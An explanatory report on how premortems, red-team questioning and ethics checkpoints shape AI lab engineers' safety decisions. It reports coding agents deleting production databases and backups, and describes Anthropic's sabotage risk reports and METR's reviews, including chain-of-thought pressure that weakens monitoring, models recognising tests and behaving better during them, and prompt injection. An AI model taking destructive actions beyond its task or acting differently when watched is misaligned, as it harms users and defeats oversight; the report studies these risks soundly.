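# Structured Reflection Prompts and Engineers' Safety Judgment at AI Labs

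## What is a structured reflection prompt, and how could it change an engineer's decision?

A structured reflection prompt is a planned question, form or conversation that makes someone examine a decision before it is final. Here, "prompt" means something a person answers, not text typed into a chatbot. Surgical teams, military planners and software companies use some version of it. At an AI lab, the hope is that such prompts improve engineers' safety judgment, meaning their decisions about which risks matter, how large they are and what to do about them. Engineers make many of these decisions when nobody is watching, such as what permissions to give a program, which test failures to ignore and whether a release can wait.

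Akhtar (2026), in *Reflective Computing*, traces the idea behind structured reflection prompts to the philosopher John Dewey, who described reflection as careful and persistent consideration of a belief in light of its grounds and consequences. Dewey thought reflection began when something interrupted a habit. Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, added that skilled people reflect during their work as well as after it. Akhtar infers that reflection needs a pause and that a designer can choose where to put it. A structured prompt puts the pause where the engineer can still change the decision.

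### A coding agent without an approver

Suppose a team at an AI lab runs an internal service with the help of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests software and runs commands on its own. An engineer approves each change the agent proposes before it reaches production, the live system that users depend on. These approvals are slowing the team down, so the team lead wants to drop them from Thursday and give the agent credentials to deploy its own changes. Nobody has mentioned that those credentials would also let the agent delete the production database and access the backups.

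The case is invented but plausible. OpenAI has described a team whose agent reviews its own changes and asks other agents for reviews until they all approve. Humans "may review pull requests" (proposed changes to the code), "but aren't required to." This practice stops just short of handing production over to agents.

Agents with too much access have already done damage elsewhere. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, an agent at a rental-management company misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the production database and backups. A 30-hour outage followed. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database used by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the production system. Lemkin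 said the database held data on more than 1,200 executives.

People disagree about what causes such incidents, and this matters to anyone writing a prompt. In December 2025 a cost-management feature of Amazon's cloud service went down. Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding tool make changes, and that the tool had set out to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. A senior employee quoted in The Stack said engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and called the outages "entirely foreseeable".

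If Amazon is right, the useful question to ask beforehand was what the credentials allowed, whereas if the employee is right, it was what the agent might do with nobody checking. The team in the example needs to ask both. People tend to call events "foreseeable" after they happen, and it still needs to be shown that a prompt would have made anyone foresee the outage.

### Four kinds of prompt

In a premortem, a team assumes its plan has already failed and lists the reasons. Klein (2007) describes the procedure in *Performing a Project Premortem*. After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why, including reasons they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic. Then each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they go round until every reason has been read. The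 manager then uses the reasons to revisit the plan. The past tense matters because people have to explain what did go wrong, rather than discuss what might, as they would in an ordinary critique. For the deployment team the question could be: "It is March, and letting the agent deploy by itself turned out to be a disaster. What happened?"

In red-team questioning, people assigned to find faults challenge a team's plan or argument. This differs from the usual meaning of "red teaming" at AI labs, which is attacking a model to find bad outputs. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) similarly distinguishes red teams, which challenge an organization's own plans and assumptions, from "red cells", which play the adversary. One of its exercises is an assumptions check. You write out the plan, mark the assumptions it states openly, then look for unstated ones behind phrases like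 "typically" or "experience has shown". For each assumption, you ask how valid it is and what the impact would be if it were wrong. At an AI lab, you might ask, "You are assuming the agent will behave in production as it did in testing. How valid is that, and what happens if it's wrong?" The handbook also encourages people to use these techniques on their own work, which is quicker but loses an outsider's independence.

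An ethics checkpoint is a point in a project where someone must answer ethical or safety questions before work continues. It might be a meeting, or a field in the release software that must be filled in before release. A typical question would be "Who could this agent harm if it makes a mistake, and what will limit the harm?" A busy team can skip a premortem but not a checkpoint, though it can still rush its answers.

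Interview-style reflection is a one-to-one conversation, with a person or a chatbot, that draws out the reasons for a decision and the alternatives to it. An interviewer might ask, "What made you decide against keeping human approval for the riskiest commands?" In *PerspectiveCoach*, Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman (2026) built a chatbot for a related purpose. A developer reads a real user complaint and restates it in their own words over several rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to discourage copying and to flag moral judgments that the user never made.

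These kinds mix in practice. A checkpoint can require a premortem, and a good red-teamer spends much of the time interviewing.

### From noticing to acting

Suppose the team holds a premortem on Tuesday, before a release on Thursday. The premortem makes the release safer only if an engineer notices the risk, judges it serious, knows a remedy, and has the authority and time to apply it. The benefit lasts beyond that release only if the engineer does the same next time.

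Psychologists have built similar chains for other behavior. Bibb Latané and John Darley proposed one in 1970 for people who witness an emergency, as Simply Psychology's *Bystander Effect In Psychology* describes. A bystander must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, assume responsibility, know what to do and decide to help, and can drop out at any step. *The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making* (2024) applies James Rest's model of moral behavior to scientists. In that model, a person needs sensitivity, reasoning, motivation and implementation to act well. Motivation means putting ethical values ahead of other ones. For the deployment team, that would mean judging the risk serious enough to miss Thursday's deadline.

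On Tuesday, one engineer writes "the agent deleted the database" in the premortem. In the discussion, somebody points out that the agent has made three hundred test deployments without trouble, and the team moves the item to the bottom of the list. *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics* (2024) defines ethical sensitivity as both recognizing an issue and attributing importance to it. The premortem helped the team recognize the risk, but they still gave it little importance. Their mistake resembles what the UK Ministry of Defence calls normalcy bias, an inability to plan for a bad event that has never occurred before.

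A prompt could also make the team take a risk seriously without helping it act. A red-team questioner might ask how the team would recover from a deletion, and people might realize that the backups would be deleted too. But they might still decide only to "monitor closely", because nobody in the room knows how to narrow the agent's credentials. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) described a similar gap across the AI field, where awareness of ethical problems was rising fast but the ability to do something about them was in its infancy. A more useful question for this team would point to an action, such as "Which commands can these credentials run, and which could you remove today?"

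An engineer may instead know what to do, which is to use credentials that cannot delete anything, keep backups out of the agent's reach, and require human approval only for destructive commands. But the permissions belong to an infrastructure team with a three-week queue, and a director has promised the work by Thursday. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) illustrates the general problem with a robot. By the time the task reaches the developers, others have decided to build it, chosen the business model and set the requirements. Developers still have the most influence over how ethical considerations are built into the software, but a prompt cannot remove the limits on the authority of engineers at AI labs. Latané and Darley's step of assuming responsibility can also fail here if five engineers each assume another has filed the request.

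Even if the premortem prompt works and Thursday's release goes out with narrow credentials, the engineer's habits may not change. In February, the same engineer might set up an agent for another service without a premortem and copy the old broad credentials from a template.

A little arithmetic shows how much can leak away. Leaving aside the next release, the chance that an engineer acts on a risk is

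P(act) = P(notice) × P(judge serious, having noticed) × P(know a remedy, having judged it serious) × P(able to apply it, knowing it).

With invented values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.12. If a prompt raises the chance of noticing from 0.5 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the product becomes 0.216. A 40-percentage-point increase in noticing therefore raises the chance of action by less than 10 points. If the engineer has no authority, the product is zero with or without the prompt.

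The later values may change too, though. A vivid premortem may also make the risk feel more serious. But people who notice a risk only because someone prompted them may care about it less than people who found it unaided. Researchers therefore have to measure whether engineers act on a risk, because they can't infer this from whether engineers notice it.

Psychologists call the failure to act on one's own judgment the "judgment-action gap". *Bridging the Divide*, which is about academic dishonesty, gives the example of students who cheat while believing that cheating is wrong. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), which is about chatbots that question students about their essays, describes a gap between reflection and result, and treats helping students turn a good conversation into a decision about the text as a design problem.

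### Four levels of evidence

Researchers can look for the effect of a prompt at different distances from the thing that matters.

Self-reports of what the prompt did for people are the easiest evidence to collect. Olson and colleagues asked developers to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "The tool helped me better consider alternative perspectives". An engineer can strongly agree and still hand over the broad credentials. People also tend to be polite about a tool someone has just shown them.

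Researchers get somewhat closer by describing a hypothetical deployment like the one above and asking engineers whether they would keep the approval step. This measures judgment as well as noticing, but engineers can choose caution without consequences because no director is waiting on a Thursday deadline.

A scored design artifact is work by an engineer, such as code, a model, a plan or a specification, that someone grades for safety. Here the engineers would write the agent's actual permission file, and graders who did not know which engineers had received the prompt would check whether the file allowed deletion. An engineer who meant to prevent deletion but wrote a file that allowed it would fail. However, graders find only the faults they look for, and an experimental task rarely involves a real product or deadline.

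The remaining level is real outcomes, such as lost data, service outages and injuries. These are what everyone cares about, but they are very hard to measure when they are rare. Suppose one such deployment in fifty ends in a serious incident, and a prompt halves that to one in a hundred. By the standard calculation, a trial would need about 2,300 deployments with the prompt and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, and few organizations could run a trial that large.

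The levels describe what researchers measured, not how well they measured it. A randomized experiment on permission files can be better evidence than a company's report that outages fell after it introduced a checkpoint. Companies tend to introduce checkpoints after a bad year, and outages would probably have fallen the next year anyway.

At every level, a prompt may affect engineers only while it is in use, so that they check the credentials when someone asks them to, or it may have a lasting effect, so that they go on checking after it is withdrawn. Klein claims something like a lasting effect for premortems, which he says sensitize a team to early signs of trouble once the project is under way. To test such a claim, researchers have to remove the prompt and measure again, which lets them calculate retention, the share of the effect that remains. A lab that pays for a one-day workshop needs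 retention, but a lab that intends to keep its checkpoint permanently doesn't, provided people keep paying attention to it.

A safety improvement can also last even if the engineer doesn't change in any lasting way. If Tuesday's premortem leads the infrastructure team to remove deletion rights from the standard template, the restriction applies to every agent later set up from it, including agents belonging to people who never heard of the premortem. Amazon similarly made peer review mandatory for production access after its December interruption.

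### Why evidence from other fields matters

No published trial appears to have tested any of these prompts on design decisions inside a frontier AI lab, one of the companies building the most capable models. The closest evidence comes from engineers and students elsewhere. Other evidence comes from operating rooms, where teams hold a time-out, a scheduled pause to check set items aloud. There is also evidence from behavioral ethics, the study of when people act on their moral standards, and from value-sensitive design, a family of methods for identifying the people a technology affects and building their values into it. How far any of this evidence applies to AI labs depends on the task.

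How quickly feedback arrives affects whether a team can learn from its answers to the prompt. A team whose agent deletes a database will usually find out the same day and can then judge whether its answers were any good. If dropping human approval slowly lets subtle security flaws into the code, the team may learn of them a year later, with no way of telling which decision caused them.

Repetition matters because someone has to write the questions in advance, which is feasible for a task that recurs in the same form, such as granting credentials to an agent. But a team decides only once to remove people from the approval process, and nobody may have written the question it most needs to consider.

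Another difference is whether people agree on the right answer. Everyone agrees that surgeons shouldn't operate on the wrong leg. Participants in research on cheating also mostly know which act is wrong, so a reminder only has to move them toward a standard they already hold. But engineers at a lab can sincerely disagree about whether human approval adds any safety, particularly if the approver signs off on forty changes a day without reading them.

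In the deployment example, evidence from operating rooms therefore applies fairly directly to the credentials check, which is routine and uncontroversial, and its failures show up quickly. That evidence applies much less to the decision about whether to drop the approvals, where studies of one-off planning decisions are a closer match. It applies even less to choices about how to train a model, because their effects may surface only after release and specialists disagree about what the safe choice would have been.

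## Do premortems find risks that teams would otherwise miss?

A premortem suits a one-off decision such as dropping human approval, because the team has to come up with the questions as well as the answers.

### Tuesday's premortem, step by step

*The Pre-Mortem*, which the US National Weather Service (NWS) condensed from a book Klein published in 2003, describes a fuller version of the procedure that takes about an hour. After going over the plan, the team lead pretends to look into a crystal ball and see a complete, embarrassing disaster. It is so bad that the team members have stopped speaking to each other, but the crystal ball doesn't show what caused it.

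Everyone now writes alone for three minutes. One engineer writes that the agent deleted the database. Another writes that it deleted the backups too, because the same credentials gave access to them. A third, who built the test environment, writes that the agent was never tested on a real database. The lead writes that customers hated the faster release schedule. They read out their items in turn, and someone lists them on a whiteboard. The team then deals with the two or three worst and books another meeting for the rest. Every three or four months, the team checks whether anything on the list has started to happen.

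EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) describes a slower version, in which participants write for up to 20 minutes without talking. EFCOG is a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, and its members have used premortems on nuclear projects for years. The paper also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. The deployment team might invite someone from the infrastructure team, who would know what the credentials can do and could get them changed.

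The team writes in silence because, EFCOG warns, the most vocal people dominate ordinary brainstorming and the others follow them, sometimes off on a tangent. If the lead asked for concerns aloud, someone might say that the agent's deployments could be slow, and the team might then spend twenty minutes on speed. An engineer who has already written "deleted the database" still has it on paper when their turn comes. Reading out one item at a time also keeps the first speaker from naming everyone else's concerns before they can.

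Private writing can bring out things that people already know but haven't said. Klein describes a project to give military planners new algorithms for air campaigns. A team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one of the algorithms wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops in the field, so users who needed quick results would wait hours. The developers had already written a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Drawing out such knowledge may be the more useful thing a premortem does at an AI lab, because the engineer who knows that the credentials give access to the backups may not want to be the one who delays Thursday's work.

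### What the 30% figure means

The research most often cited for premortems is a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. *The premortem*, a review of the evidence on Jason Collins's website, points out that people in the study who took an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues never assessed whether the reasons were any good. Klein overstates this result, writing that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%." The stronger claim has spread, and EFCOG repeats a version of it in its instructions to project teams.

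A team that would have listed ten reasons might therefore list thirteen. The three extra reasons could include a problem with the backups, or they could all be about other things, such as a flood, a strike or a lawsuit.

The usual name for the technique, "prospective hindsight", also does not distinguish between two changes to the ordinary question, "What might go wrong?" A premortem treats the failure as certain and places it in the past. A team could make either change alone. "The agent is going to delete the database in March. Why?" describes a certain failure in the future, and "The agent may have deleted the database last night. If it did, why?" describes a possible failure in the past.

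Certainty seems the more likely of the two to matter. A person asked "what might go wrong?" can answer that probably nothing will, and the agent's three hundred trouble-free test deployments are a good argument for that. Once the lead states the failure as a fact, citing those tests no longer answers the question. Klein gives a similar explanation in the NWS version. He says that even people who worry about a plan unconsciously assume it will work, which limits what they think of. If that is right, a team lead who finds the crystal ball silly could just say "This will fail. Tell me why" and the exercise would work nearly as well.

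### Better risks, or only more of them

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) did measure quality, in an experiment that *The premortem* describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to list the risks of the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse.

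A panel of senior faculty scored the results without knowing which technique had produced them. A risk counted as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility, and a change to the plan had to score above 70 for both creativity and usefulness. The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and recommended more effective changes. Because the scenario came from a real project, the panel could also check which teams had spotted the "black swans", the rare and potentially catastrophic problems that the project had missed, and the premortem teams were better at spotting them.

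This is the best evidence that premortems find risks that teams would otherwise miss. Nobody carried out the plans, but the history of the real project gives a rough idea of what would have mattered. The experiment was small, though. Its 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, which makes between 17 and 25 teams, or about ten for each technique. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem did better "in three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests that it didn't in others.

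It is also hard to tell which part of the premortem helped. Klein's procedure combines an imagined failure with private writing and turn-taking, and conventional brainstorming has none of these. The private writing might account for much of the gain. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) cites a meta-analysis which found that people who brainstorm separately produce more unique ideas than people who brainstorm as a group. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit a team would lose if it imagined the failure but skipped the writing.

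No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested premortems with AI developers. In the nearest recent work, *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models, instructing them to list possible harms, analyze their consequences and set constraints before answering. They tested this on requests that would breach professional ethics in law, medicine or finance, and had other models grade the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. One small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, averaged 3.38 with no special instructions and 3.50 when told to reason step by step, but 2.17 when it listed harms first. The improvement must have come from the listing, since the model faced no social pressure from colleagues or managers. This is at most a hint about engineers, and the models were told to consider what harm might follow, whereas a premortem has participants assume that the project has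 already failed.

Premortems can miss risks that a more structured review later finds. EFCOG analyzed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site, which produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each. Projects there later went through a review that took one part of the work at a time and used guide lists. Of the 425 risks in the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and 112 from the later reviews.

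EFCOG considered this a success and recommended the technique. But the premortems came first, when the obvious risks had yet to be found, and there were no projects without premortems for comparison. About a fifth of the premortem risks fell into the two most serious grades, and EFCOG found roughly the same mix among the 112 risks identified later, so the premortems had missed about twenty serious risks. The deployment team should still go through the permission file line by line after its premortem.

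### Is lower confidence an improvement?

Most premortem experiments have measured how confident people are in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and had them evaluate it in one of five ways. According to *The premortem*, confidence fell about twice as far with the premortem as when students listed pros and cons, or cons only. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. The researchers attributed the premortem's effects to both treating the failure as certain and focusing on reasons for it.

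Keysor and colleagues partly separated those two explanations. They showed 53 students a plan for dealing with a security breach at their university, which gave everyone five days to change their email password. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed, some imagined that it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure had lower confidence than the unrelated-task group. Imagined success is also certain and in the past, so certainty and hindsight don't lower confidence by themselves. In a second experiment, with 43 students, a premortem done alone lowered confidence about as much as one done in a group.

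Nobody carried out the flu plan or the password plan in these experiments. That is a serious gap, because a drop in confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to start with. Forecasters often score a prediction by its squared error. If a plan's true chance of success is *p* and a team puts it at *f*, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²,

where lower is better. Suppose a premortem takes the deployment team from 95% confident to 75%. If the true chance of avoiding a serious incident is 60%, the second term falls from about 0.12 to 0.02, and the team's forecast is much better. If the true chance is 98%, the term rises from about 0.001 to 0.05, and the premortem has made the forecast worse. A useful premortem would lower confidence in the broad credentials and leave confidence in the narrow ones more or less alone. An exercise that makes people gloomy about every plan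 doesn't help them choose between plans.

Older studies tested a similar exercise called "consider the opposite", in which people look for reasons why their own view might be wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1980 that it made people's confidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions more realistic. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, tested it on real outcomes. They asked 481 American lawyers with cases heading for trial to name the minimum result they would count as a win and to estimate their chance of getting it. Before making the estimate, a randomly chosen group had to give reasons why they might fall short. The researchers called the lawyers after the cases ended to find out the results.

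Giving reasons first didn't change the lawyers' average confidence, which was 64.3% in both groups, while 57% of all the lawyers reached their goals. Lawyers who started out confident were about equally overconfident in both groups. The only apparent benefit was for lawyers who put their chances below 45%, who were too pessimistic unless they had given reasons first.

The lawyers' exercise wasn't a premortem, because they worked alone and considered why they might fail rather than imagining that they already had. They also listed few reasons. About 42% of those who gave any gave just one, and 18 of the lawyers who were asked for reasons first declined to name any. But the lawyers are the only people in this research whose confidence anyone checked against outcomes, and listing reasons didn't make their confidence more accurate.

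Jørgensen's *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism* reports signs that a more thorough search for risks can make estimates less realistic. In one of its four experiments, 50 Polish software developers estimated how long a database system would take to build. Those who first named only the most important risk gave a median estimate of 316 hours. The others first thought back over past projects, listed as many risks as they could and rated each one. Their median estimate was 200 hours, and they were more confident of not overrunning. Four companies that had built essentially the same system had taken a median of about 700 hours.

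The other three experiments found differences in the same direction, but the samples were small and most of the differences could have been due to chance. The pooled evidence is only suggestive. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine separate tests, gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the four confidence results and about 0.11 for the three sets of hour estimates.

Jørgensen offers a plausible explanation. People tend to list their worst risk first and minor ones last, and their overall sense of danger follows whatever came to mind last. Fifteen of the Polish developers who made long lists rated their first risk as highly severe, but only three rated their last one that way. Listing risks may also make people feel they have them under control. Jørgensen deliberately chose simple projects, in which extra thought would rarely uncover anything important, so the result may not carry over to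 an agent that can delete a production database. The result does support the NWS advice to return to the two or three worst items at the end, so that the team finishes with its most serious risks in mind.

### Blaming the weather

A premortem can lower people's confidence for reasons they can't control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted basketball playoff or fantasy football results, set health goals, or solved anagrams. Some explained an imagined failure. Others explained an imagined success, thought about the outcome without knowing whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise.

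As in the earlier experiments, the premortem lowered confidence, most clearly when compared with imagining success. But people who did a premortem were more likely to attribute the failure to things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less likely to mention their own skill or effort. They also did no more than anyone else to improve their results when they could, such as by doing more research or changing a prediction.

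Bad luck is a fair explanation for a wrong basketball prediction, so blaming luck may be partly honest there. It is harder to excuse when someone misses a health goal. Similarly, only about 3% of the lawyers' first reasons for failure concerned the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers in the case, including themselves.

On the deployment team, the equivalent would be writing "the model provider shipped a bad update" instead of "we gave the agent permission to delete things". Both might be true, but the team can fix only the permissions by Thursday. Gandhi and colleagues tested people individually, and a team may do better because one member can name a decision that another would rather forget. The lead could also add a second round of writing about what the team did or failed to do that allowed the failure, though none of these researchers tested that.

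### When teams carried out the plan

Two studies followed teams as they carried out the work. In *Premortem light* (2016), researchers at Michigan Tech had 48 cadets from the university's officer-training program tackle six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, made fewer errors, and took no longer overall. This is the clearest evidence that a premortem can change what people do. The setting was favorable, though, because the cadets found out almost at once whether a plan worked and could easily change it.

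Changing a plan is harder in software, where people have already put work into the design. Roose, Lehman and Veinott studied ten teams (68 people) that held premortems early in a year-long video game project (*Premortems in Game Development Teams*, 2023). Teams listed an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching paths. Most teams knew what to do about this, but surprisingly few of them cut the design back.

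There was no comparison group, so some of these worries might have come up without a premortem. The teams' reluctance to simplify still matters, because simplifying was the remedy that required them to give up something they wanted. The deployment team would give up very little by keeping the backups out of the agent's reach, and a premortem may well be enough to get that done. It may not be enough to make the team keep human approval for destructive commands, because that would undo part of what the team lead wanted to gain.

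## Does questioning by a red team change decisions?

In a premortem, the team judges its own list of possible failures. A lead who wants to drop human approval can read "the agent deleted the database" on the whiteboard and still decide that the risk doesn't justify missing Thursday's deadline. Red-team questioning brings in someone else to question the lead about that risk.

A colleague might challenge the team's reasoning by asking why three hundred trouble-free test deployments should reassure anyone about production. Attacking the agent would not test that reasoning.

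### Arguing against a plan on purpose

Researchers have mostly studied two techniques. In devil's advocacy, as a Macmillan textbook defines it, group members test a proposal by raising counterarguments, even ones they don't believe. In dialectical inquiry, they must also propose an alternative, a requirement Cosier treats as the basic difference between the two.

A devil's advocate on the deployment team would say that the test database held no real data and the agent had no reason to delete it, so the tests prove very little. Someone using dialectical inquiry would add a rival plan, such as letting the agent deploy routine changes alone while a person still approves anything destructive. The team would have to argue for one plan over the other. That might help engineers who see the risk but don't know what to do about it.

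Both techniques seem to work better than no challenge at all. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making* (Valacich and Schwenk) summarizes earlier research as showing that groups did better with either technique than with an expert's advice and no built-in conflict. Researchers have agreed less on which technique is better. Cosier notes that several field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while other studies favored devil's advocacy. *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) pooled past results to try to resolve the dispute.

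The choice between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry may depend on what a team needs. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. The groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to finish a plan. The deployment team should probably accept the delay, since its most dangerous mistake is a wrong assumption about what the credentials allow.

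A better plan in an exercise does not necessarily lead to a better result for an organization. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), which draws on 78 articles, notes that four decades of research on disagreement over company strategy had produced no consistent findings about its effects. Most of that disagreement arose without anyone being asked to object, so it is only loosely comparable to questioning by a red team.

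### When the objector means it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks that assigning someone to object loses most of the benefit of real disagreement. In an early experiment, a devil's advocate mainly led people to shore up the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one the group knew agreed with the assigned position, one it knew disagreed, and one whose real view it didn't know. The sincere dissenter did better than all three on the number and quality of solutions people came up with.

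*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), a first-person account of this research, reports that sincere and assigned dissenters made identical arguments, so the arguments can't explain why the assigned dissenters did worse. Role-players' lack of belief in what they say can't be the whole explanation either, because a devil's advocate who was known to believe the assigned position also did worse. Nemeth's explanation, in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that a person who truly believes something different stimulates your own thinking, whereas you can't argue with someone who is pretending.

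If this carries over to engineers, the lead should avoid asking the one person with real doubts about the credentials to play devil's advocate, because everyone else could then treat those doubts as an act. It would be better to ask who actually disagrees, or to ask someone from the infrastructure team for an honest opinion. But Nemeth and colleagues measured the ideas people had, and nobody in their experiment had to give up a plan they wanted.

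A lab can also appoint reviewers to look for faults and let them report that they found none. They are assigned the job but give their sincere opinions, which puts them somewhere between Nemeth's two conditions. Anthropic has done this with its risk reports, and both the company and its reviewers have published enough to trace what the reviewers' questions changed.

### What reviewers changed in Anthropic's pilot report

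In 2025 a team at Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of its own. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), a talk by the report's lead author, describes six months of work that involved talking to hundreds of people. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the report, as did METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has no financial relationship with Anthropic. The Stress-Testing team looks for holes in the evaluations other people run and the safeguards they build, and its leader calls it a "second line of defense" in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*.

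The appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the review proceeded. Anthropic shared a draft on August 20. METR replied with a checklist of assumptions and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one and briefly explain its answer. METR also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had done only one interview by publication. It then asked for more detail in five areas.

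One of those requests uncovered a mistake. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the text a worse guide to what the model is doing. On the checklist, Anthropic answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The authors then revised parts of the report.

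This is the clearest case of a reviewer's question changing a lab's stated view of its own model. Anthropic first gave a reassuring answer to the checklist question and corrected it only after METR asked what it was based on. The deployment team could likewise wrongly answer "no" to "Can the agent delete the backups?" A questioner who then asked to see the permission file would find out whether the answer was true.

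An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, meaning issues that cast real doubt on a claim without overturning the report's conclusion. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. METR and the Stress-Testing team agreed that the risk was low.

The authors didn't accept every criticism. Anthropic (2025) cited the model's vulnerability to prompt injection, in which planted text hijacks a model, as one sign that it could carry out only limited plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, but the sentence stayed. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they don't endorse every concern in the two reviews and that more time might have settled some of the disagreements. They published on October 28 without settling them because they thought the subject too timely to wait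 for consensus.

### Did anything change besides the report?

Anthropic says it focused its edits after August 20 on "clarifying the situation as it existed rather than introducing new safeguards." An appendix lists safeguards that would reduce the risk further, such as monitoring more of the company's internal use of its models, but the list is mainly meant to help Anthropic set priorities.

Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with both review teams "supported changes to our alignment-related practices", including training to make the model's reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Anthropic also says it moved away from putting pressure on the chain of thought in two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. METR had recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure, so its questions probably helped. But Anthropic credits both the drafting and the reviews, and we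 can't know what it would have done without the reviewers.

Writing the report also turned up problems. Bowman mentions a file-permissions issue that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of the nine routes to harm the report considered. The authors found it by working through scenarios one by one, much as a team does in a premortem, and an outside reviewer might not have known to ask about it.

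The training change may not have lasted, either. Anthropic published another Risk Report in August 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), lists the failures Anthropic disclosed, including that it had exposed chain-of-thought reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". METR's question had revealed the same problem a year earlier. Anthropic had corrected the document and changed its practice, but apparently still lacked a reliable way to keep the problem from recurring.

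### The 2026 reviews

Anthropic's next report of this kind covered Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the review began on February 11, a day after the report's publication date as given by Anthropic (2026). METR asked for more information on over two dozen points and sent a draft review on February 25. Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

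METR raised two significant issues. First, it wanted Anthropic to spell out what capabilities a model would need to cause the harms in question, ideally in testable claims. Second, Anthropic had based a central argument on the idea that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for results. METR pointed out that they could also come from earlier stages.

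A list of issues can get shorter because the reviewer changed its mind, as METR sometimes did, and not because the team fixed something. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. In private correspondence, METR learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks but that Anthropic had done a basic human check of those. This and other details about the scan persuaded METR to downgrade its objection from significant to minor. Using issue counts to measure a red team's influence therefore mixes up corrections to the team's work with corrections to the reviewer's judgment.

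METR's requests had less effect when they required more work. In 2025 it had recommended testing how well models can tell an evaluation from real use, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. It had also recommended better ways to establish what a model can't do. In March 2026 its two main objections were that Anthropic hadn't analyzed in depth how well its models recognize tests and had offered very little evidence of what they can't do. Answering these objections would take new experiments, whereas rewriting could resolve most of the issues that disappeared in February and March. Similarly, the video game teams that held premortems accepted that their games were too complex but seldom simplified them.

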